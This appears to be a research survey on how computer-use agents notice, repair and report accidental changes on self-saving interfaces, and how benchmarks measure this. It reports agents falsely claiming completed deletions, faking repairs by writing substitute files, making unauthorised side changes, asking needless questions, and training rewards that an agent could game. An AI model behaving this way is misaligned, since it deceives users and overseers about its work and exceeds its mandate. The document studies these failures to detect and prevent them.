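A recovery had to pass two checks: the screen had to look almost identical to the earlier one, and replaying the rest of the original actions had to complete the task. The replay can catch changes that don't show in a screenshot, such as an altered settings file. Human reviewers judged 81% of a sample of cases that passed only one check to be failures, which is decent evidence against accepting a matching screenshot as proof of a repair.

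Without an instruction to go back, the agents rarely did. These are the success rates on the Linux desktop, in percent:

| Agent | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The three best agents did worse with more time. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't overcome the agents' limitations, but a more charitable explanation is that an agent trying only to finish its task can correct the mistake and move on. Given ten steps, it may be well past the state it was supposed to restore. The low rates show that agents seldom return to an earlier state by themselves, but they don't measure how often agents fix their mistakes in some other way.

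The explicit instruction raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the two desktops. The general-purpose models gained more than EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which their developers had trained specifically to operate screens. The team suspects that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. The practical lesson for operators is to tell the agent exactly which state to restore, because it may not try to restore anything without that instruction.

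It is less clear whether recovery helps agents finish more tasks. When the team added an automatic error detector and a recovery step, the share of tasks completed rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS. The team ran each setting twice, with a spread of up to four points, so most of these differences could be noise.

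A failed repair can also cause the next mistake. In one run, the agent believed it had restored a screen with a font menu open, so it scrolled down to look for Times New Roman, but a terminal window was covering the screen. On a settings page that saves automatically, the same mistake could change something else.

The team ran the tests on isolated machines and left out tasks that needed Google Drive, so the agents didn't have to deal with colleagues' edits or emails already sent. Repairs on live shared services are probably harder.

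### How people notice and deal with accidents

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from people who use web-browsing agents. The researchers read 1,850 Reddit posts and kept 221 that described problems. They also interviewed 14 users, 12 of them men, for 30 to 40 minutes each.

Some accidents were easy to notice. One agent clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. Another ordered two items instead of one without telling the user. A third chose flights on the 18th and 27th when the user had asked for the 19th and 26th. People seem to have noticed such mistakes by watching the agent or seeing a wrong result. Collecting reports from people's posts would miss most silent changes to settings, because people don't post about changes they haven't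 noticed.

The users had little confidence that an agent could correct its own mistakes. One said that agents rarely know how, and described an agent that kept entering and leaving a settings menu in search of an item it couldn't find. Users watched closely, took over when something looked risky, and required confirmation for sensitive steps. Some ran the agent in a virtual machine or on a second device, or kept it away from important documents. These precautions work, but they use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. One user found it hard to stop an agent partway through a task.

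Zhang and colleagues didn't aim to measure how common each problem was, and the Reddit posts mix experiences with fears. For example, several people worried that an agent might delete all their files, but didn't report that one had. The agents were also early ones.

### When to ask before repairing

Li and colleagues collected 1,130 judgments from people comparing pairs of written recovery plans for accidents caused by agents. People generally valued speed and a tight focus on the problem more than thoroughness or long-term prevention. In scenarios about access to accounts and systems, which are the closest to the sharing switch, they gave more weight to good communication and consulting the user. Agreement between judges was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so an agent can't assume that its user shares the average preference.

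The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry out repairs on 50 simulated tasks. When a small model trained on those judgments first picked the best of ten plans, people preferred the resulting repair to the one the agent made unaided an estimated 67% of the time. So it helps to compare several repairs before starting one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, requires an agent to stay within the scope agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Repairing an accidental change can easily exceed that scope. For example, a user who asked about sharing options hasn't authorised the agent to send an apology to 200 colleagues, even if the apology is sensible.

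Waiting for permission to undo a change can also do harm. If the shop sells the mispriced product once every 20 minutes and the user takes half an hour to reply, the shop loses about 72, which is 48 per sale over an average of 1.5 sales. The agent should retype 49.00 at once, as long as it recorded the old price and nobody has changed the price since. It should also turn off the sharing switch immediately and ask about the email afterwards.

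The agent should ask first if:

- it isn't sure what the earlier value was
- somebody has changed the value since, or built on it
- the repair would delete a record, as agents tried to do in the *EnvOS* clinic test, or restore a whole version
- the repair would contact people, move money or need more access than the agent has

### What the report must contain

The agent should tell the user what changed and when, how it found out, what it restored, what it couldn't restore, and anything it couldn't check. This report should come before the answer to the user's original question, so the user is less likely to miss it.

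Agents don't always report honestly. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulated everyday apps under pressures such as usage limits and competing instructions, and compared their reports with records of what they had done. In one email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, but reported deleting every eligible thread. Claude Opus 5 made no misleading reports in the runs that the automated judge could classify, so honest reporting under pressure is possible.

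The team sorts misleading reports into three kinds, and an agent could give any of them after the sharing accident. "I didn't change any settings" would be falsification, a false statement. "The file is shared with the same four people as before" would be concealment if the agent knew about the download and left it out. "There may have been a brief change to the sharing status" would be equivocation, because it plays down a problem the agent fully understood.

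An agent may also fake a repair. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't obtain a document, wrote one themselves and saved it under the requested filename. An agent that has destroyed a file and rewritten it from memory has to say so clearly in its report.

For the sharing switch, a good report could read:

> I accidentally shared "Salaries 2027" with the whole company for 40 seconds today, from 10:14:05 to 10:14:45. I turned on "Anyone in the company can view" to see its options, and the page saved the change at once. I found this out from the activity log at 10:16. Sharing is off again, and I checked in a new session at 10:17 that only the original four people have access. I can't take back the email that the program sent to 200 employees, or the copy that Dana Reyes downloaded at 10:14:31. The log doesn't record views, so other people may have read the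 file. I haven't contacted anyone. Do you want to speak to Dana yourself, or should I draft a message for you to check?

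## Testing how an agent handles interfaces that save by themselves

Most tests of computer-use agents report a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked. Suppose the task is to add a colleague to a project, and the agent does so but also turns on "Weekly summary for everyone". A checker that looks only for the colleague's name counts the run as a success. In a run of another task, the agent gives up halfway through an invoice and leaves a numbered draft in the accounts. The checker counts one failure, as it would if the agent had given up before typing anything.

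This gap is common. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents that do office work mainly by typing commands, notes that its checkers confirm only that the requested data exists at the end. An agent still passes if it also creates a second record or edits something the task never mentioned.

### Comparing stored data before and after a run

State comparison closes most of this gap. A program records the stored data before and after a run, then checks every difference against a list of changes the task requires and a list of changes it forbids. The run passes if it made all the required changes and none of the forbidden ones. Nobody can name every setting an agent might change, so the forbidden list is usually "everything else", with exceptions for values that change by themselves, such as the time of the last sign-in. If the user only asked a question, no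 changes are required, and any difference outside those exceptions is an accident.

AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing coding agents, already checked for unexpected changes in 2024. BreakingWeb later did the same for protected data on websites. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and makes unrequested changes its main measure. It presents SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, each with a goal and a separate list of permitted changes. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* the set the user authorised, the unauthorised changes are

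*U* = *W* \ *A*,

meaning everything in *W* that isn't in *A*. The permitted changes also include a little bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read when the agent replies to it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also commented on a related support ticket, and a success rate would still count all four as successful.

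Across the whole test, 12.8% of the runs that met their goal included an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as unauthorised. On the other tasks the figure was 4.1%, which better measures how often an agent completes a clear task but also changes something it shouldn't. The instructions were all harmless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that ordinary requests can lead agents to make harmful changes nobody asked for.

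Which changes are forbidden is partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 of SABENCH's possible changes without seeing the official answers. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and the majority matched the official answer on 72 of those. Testers should therefore settle the two lists before running any agent, or they will be tempted to excuse whatever the agent did.

SABENCH examines each change the agent made, so a change the agent later reversed still counts. It can read the changes from the agent's commands because a command such as "reply to this email" plainly makes a change. An agent that operates a screen only clicks and types, and the same click may or may not save. A test of such an agent therefore has to record changes at the server.

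The comparison program needs testing too. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted known damage in every type of database they used to check that their program detected it. They also had a false alarm in one run with a read-only task, when all the data disappeared although nothing the agent sent could have deleted it. They suspect that their own test software had restarted the server. A few runs with no agent would help reveal faults like this.

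### LegacyWorld

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the subject, because its agents operate ordinary programs through the screen and its scoring includes stored data. The researchers built it while developing a product that automates old business software. People who did such work for a living had told them that a successful demonstration wasn't enough, because a failed run could leave a damaged record behind.

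LegacyWorld has 28 tasks in Windows programs, including software for dental practices, clinics and accounting. Practitioners confirmed that 18 of them resemble real work. Each task has a starting state, a goal, and lists of allowed and forbidden changes. Every run starts in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers discard afterwards. The test program takes a snapshot, lets the agent work for up to 15 minutes, takes another snapshot and compares the two. For the dental software, it compares the patient database itself before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes to rows and fields.

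The test then combines what the agent reported with what the program found, which gives four outcomes. These are the results in percent when the agents had step-by-step instructions written by experts:

| Agent | Reported success, result valid | Did not finish, data intact | Reported success, result invalid | Did not finish, unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
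| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 |

The last two columns together are the unsafe outcomes. Kimi K2.5 had the most, in 10 of the 28 tasks (35.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks and had three unsafe outcomes. GPT-5.4 had none, but it completed only one task. Reintjes and colleagues call this a conservative profile, but GPT-5.4 may have worked badly with LegacyWorld's software rather than acted cautiously. It met the goal in 88% of SABENCH's tasks, where it could use commands instead of a screen.

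In one run, an agent had to add a new patient to the dental software. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database comparison showed that the program had stored the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A checker that relied on the agent's report would have passed the run, and the practice might have discovered the error only when an insurer rejected a bill. If the agent had given up without saving anything, somebody would only have had to redo the task.

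"Unsafe" also covers wrong answers, though, so an agent that looks up a patient and returns the wrong record number has an unsafe outcome even if it changed nothing. Eleven of the 28 tasks involve only looking something up or opening a program, and in seven of those the main check is the value the agent returned. The table gives one combined rate for wrong answers and altered data, so you can't tell from it how often an agent accidentally saved something while looking around.

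Each agent also did the tasks with instructions that another AI model had written from a screen recording of an expert. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 50% of the tasks, but its unsafe rate stayed at 10.7%, and Kimi K2.5's unsafe rate didn't change either. The extra failures mostly left the data intact. This suggests that an agent with poorer instructions may fail more often without doing more damage. But each agent did each task only once per set of instructions, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

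### When an AI model judges the recording

State comparison needs access to the stored data, which testers rarely have on somebody else's website, so they often ask an AI model to judge a recording of the run instead. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents such a judge, called the Universal Verifier. It first writes scoring criteria from the task alone, then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the run.

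A list of criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do, so the judge makes a separate pass over the recording to look for side effects nobody requested. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart. No criterion mentioned the cart, but the judge caught the addition in the separate pass.

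The judge gives two scores. The outcome score records whether a reasonable user would consider the job done, and an unrequested side effect almost always makes it a failure. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and the agent loses only some of the points for the same side effect, depending on how serious it is. This division is sensible for diagnosing an agent's mistakes, but the outcome score or a direct count of side effects is a better measure of accidental saves, because an agent can cause a side effect and still get a high process score.

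The judge recorded very few side effects, between 0.002 and 0.020 per run depending on the agent and the task set, perhaps partly because it has access only to screenshots, actions and the agent's messages, not the stored data. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that silent saves are rare.

Replacing the AI judge with a person would not solve the problem, because people miss things in recordings too. When human reviewers of 106 runs saw the AI judge's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts on the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure.

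Checkers can also mark a successful run as a failure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five well-known tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. In 4.7%, the task itself was broken, for example because a website required visitors to prove they were human.

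The errors varied with the checking method. WorkArena, which inspects the records in a business program, gave no wrong verdicts among 24. OSWorld, which inspects the final state of files and applications, wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs because its checkers did not allow for other valid ways to do the task. Inspecting stored data therefore helps only if the checker accepts every valid result.

Dong and colleagues didn't review any runs that the tests had marked as successes. Those runs matter more for studying accidental saves, because they would include any run that finished its task and also changed another setting. It is unknown how many such runs are counted in the usual success rates.

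### The same task on two versions of one screen

These tests can't isolate the effect of automatic saving on an agent's accident rate. LegacyWorld's programs differ in many ways besides how they save. The StaR switch tests and BreakingWeb mostly give the agent a setting or a record to correct, so they provide little evidence about an agent asked only to look something up. A better experiment would give the same agent the same question on two versions of one screen, one with a Save button and one that saves automatically.

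No published study appears to have made this comparison as of early December 2026, but several have used the same method for other purposes. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the task, the stored data and the model fixed and changes only the tools' interface. In *A Decade in a Day* (2026), agents do the same tasks in several releases of one program. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that redesigning a screen raised one model's success rate by up to 35 percentage points.

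The closest study is probably *Affora* (Gao, 2026), which varied one design principle at a time and found that extra confirmation steps made tasks longer for agents. It didn't measure whether those steps prevented accidents. All of this work suggests that the missing experiment would be practical, since researchers already know how to vary a screen while keeping the task the same.

The notification page would make a good first test, in two versions that both start with the weekly summary off. One version sends nothing to the server until the agent presses Save, while the other stores each change at once and has no Save button. Both have fourteen simulated team members and a simulated outbox that catches their emails.

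The instruction is a question, such as "Which days can the weekly summary go out on?" It shouldn't tell the agent to avoid changes, because most users wouldn't think to add that. In one of their tasks, Kaya and colleagues did warn the agent of a freeze on changes, and asked only how many orders were cancelled. Running the experiment with and without a warning would show how much the warning helps.

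The agent also needs a safe way to find the answer, such as a help page that lists the days. Without one, an agent facing the self-saving version could only ask the user or change real data by accident. A scripted user should answer the agent's questions, because an agent that asks and gets no reply will look less useful than it is.

The experiment should use several pages, since an agent might happen to recognise any one of them. They should include text fields that save after a pause, forms that save when the cursor leaves a field, and shared documents, each with a matching version that saves only when the agent clicks Save. After each run, the test program should close the page and wait for delayed saves before making the final comparison. It should also keep the server's list of every change.

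### What to measure

Five measures cover the course of an accident and the cost of avoiding one:

| Measure | What the testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental commits | Runs in which the server stored a change the user hadn't requested | All runs with a question |
| Share noticed | Runs in which the agent recognised that it had changed something | Runs with an accidental commit |
| Share repaired | Runs in which every stored value was right again at the end | Runs with an accidental commit |
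| Share reported | Runs in which the agent told the user what had changed | Runs with an accidental commit |
| Needless refusals | Runs in which the agent gave up, or asked permission, although it could have found the answer safely | All runs with a question |

Noticing is the hardest to judge, because it happens inside the agent. Testers can look for signs of it in the agent's messages and actions, for example whether it re-read the setting. They shouldn't infer it from a repair, because some agents may switch a control back out of tidiness, without realising that the page had saved anything. Such an agent would never mention the emails.

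Repair should also be tested separately, using scenarios that begin after the damage, like the 50 that Li and colleagues built. Otherwise, an agent that rarely notices its accidents will attempt few repairs for testers to study.

To test whether an agent reports damage, testers need to give it enough time to write its final message. In the database study, at least 20% of the damaging runs left no usable account of the damage, mostly because the agent had used up its permitted turns. Testers should count those runs separately from runs in which the agent finished but didn't mention the damage.

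Suppose an agent does 200 runs on self-saving pages and causes 40 accidents. It notices 16 of them, repairs 24 and reports 10. The accident rate is 20%, and 60% of the accidents end with the right value in place. But in 30 of the 200 runs, or 15%, the agent changed the user's data and never said so. Users would probably care most about that last figure, which no single row of the table gives.

SABENCH shows why the table should include needless refusals. It counts something similar: clear tasks that an agent left undone while asking a question. Of the eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, at 5.5%, but the highest rate of unnecessary questions, at 17.3%. When three models were told in a separate trial to confirm risky changes first, the share of runs with unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by 13–17 percentage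 points. Nobody answered the agents' questions in that trial, so the drop in completed tasks would be smaller with a real user, though the user would have to spend time answering.

### How many runs the experiment needs

An agent that causes no accidents in a short test may still cause them fairly often. If its true accident rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

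*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent runs with no accident | Accident rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 28 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the highest unsafe rate compatible with a clean record. GPT-5.4 had no unsafe outcomes in LegacyWorld's 28 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of one in ten. Claude Opus 4.6 had three, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%. The test can't establish that GPT-5.4 is the safer of the two, and the comparison is weaker still because GPT-5.4 completed so little.

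The runs also have to be independent, and repeating a task doesn't achieve that. In the database study, repeats of the same task by the same model had the same outcome in 94–96% of cases. The Apache Cassandra database had no permanent losses in 432 runs with its standard settings. If all 432 were independent, the true loss rate would probably be below 0.9%. But they came from only 36 differently worded tasks, and with 36 independent runs and no losses, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The wordings also came in groups of three with almost the same results, so the real limit could be higher still. Testers would therefore learn much more from testing sixty different pages than from testing one page sixty times.

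Comparing the two versions of a page takes fewer runs than measuring a low accident rate precisely, because each page serves as its own control. Only pages where exactly one version had an accident help show whether the versions differ. If automatic saving made no difference, the accident on each of these pages would be equally likely to occur on either version, like a coin toss. Six such pages, all with the accident on the self-saving version, would be fairly convincing evidence of a difference, since the chance of six tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If the accident rate is 20% with automatic saving and zero with a Save button, testing 40 pages in both versions gives an 84% chance of finding at least six such pages.

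Forty pairs would be enough to detect a large effect, but not to compare several agents or to learn which kinds of page cause accidents. At a 20% accident rate, they would also produce only about eight accidents, too few to say much about how often the agent notices, repairs or reports them. Reasonably precise estimates would require perhaps a hundred accidents, or 500 runs.

### Using the same measures in training

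Developers could also use these measures to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A server log works well for scoring because it records silent saves whether or not the agent reports them.

If the score counts only unwanted changes, the agent may learn to do nothing. When the user has only asked a question, an agent that never touches the page changes no stored data and so gets a perfect score.

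Adding a reward for the right answer helps, but if the penalty for accidents is too large, doing nothing can still score better than exploring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an accidental commit loses *c* points. An agent that tries the switches finds the answer in 90% of runs and causes an accident in 20%, so it averages 0.9 − 0.2*c*. An agent that does nothing averages 0, which is better once *c* exceeds 4.5. Reading the help page would score better than either, but an agent that hasn't tried it may settle for doing nothing and never discover this.

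Developers can reduce the risk by including tasks that require a change and by penalizing needless refusals. *AssetForge* (2026) generates practice tasks for office agents and discards any that an agent could pass by doing nothing. A question about a settings page should meet the same standard, so the score must depend on the agent's answer as well as on whether the data changed.

Rewards for repairing and reporting accidents need similar care. An agent that reports an accident should lose fewer points than one that hides it, but it should still lose some. If a good report earned more points than the accident took away, the agent could raise its score by flipping switches and then reporting the changes. If the score took points off only for reported accidents, training would teach the agent not to report them.
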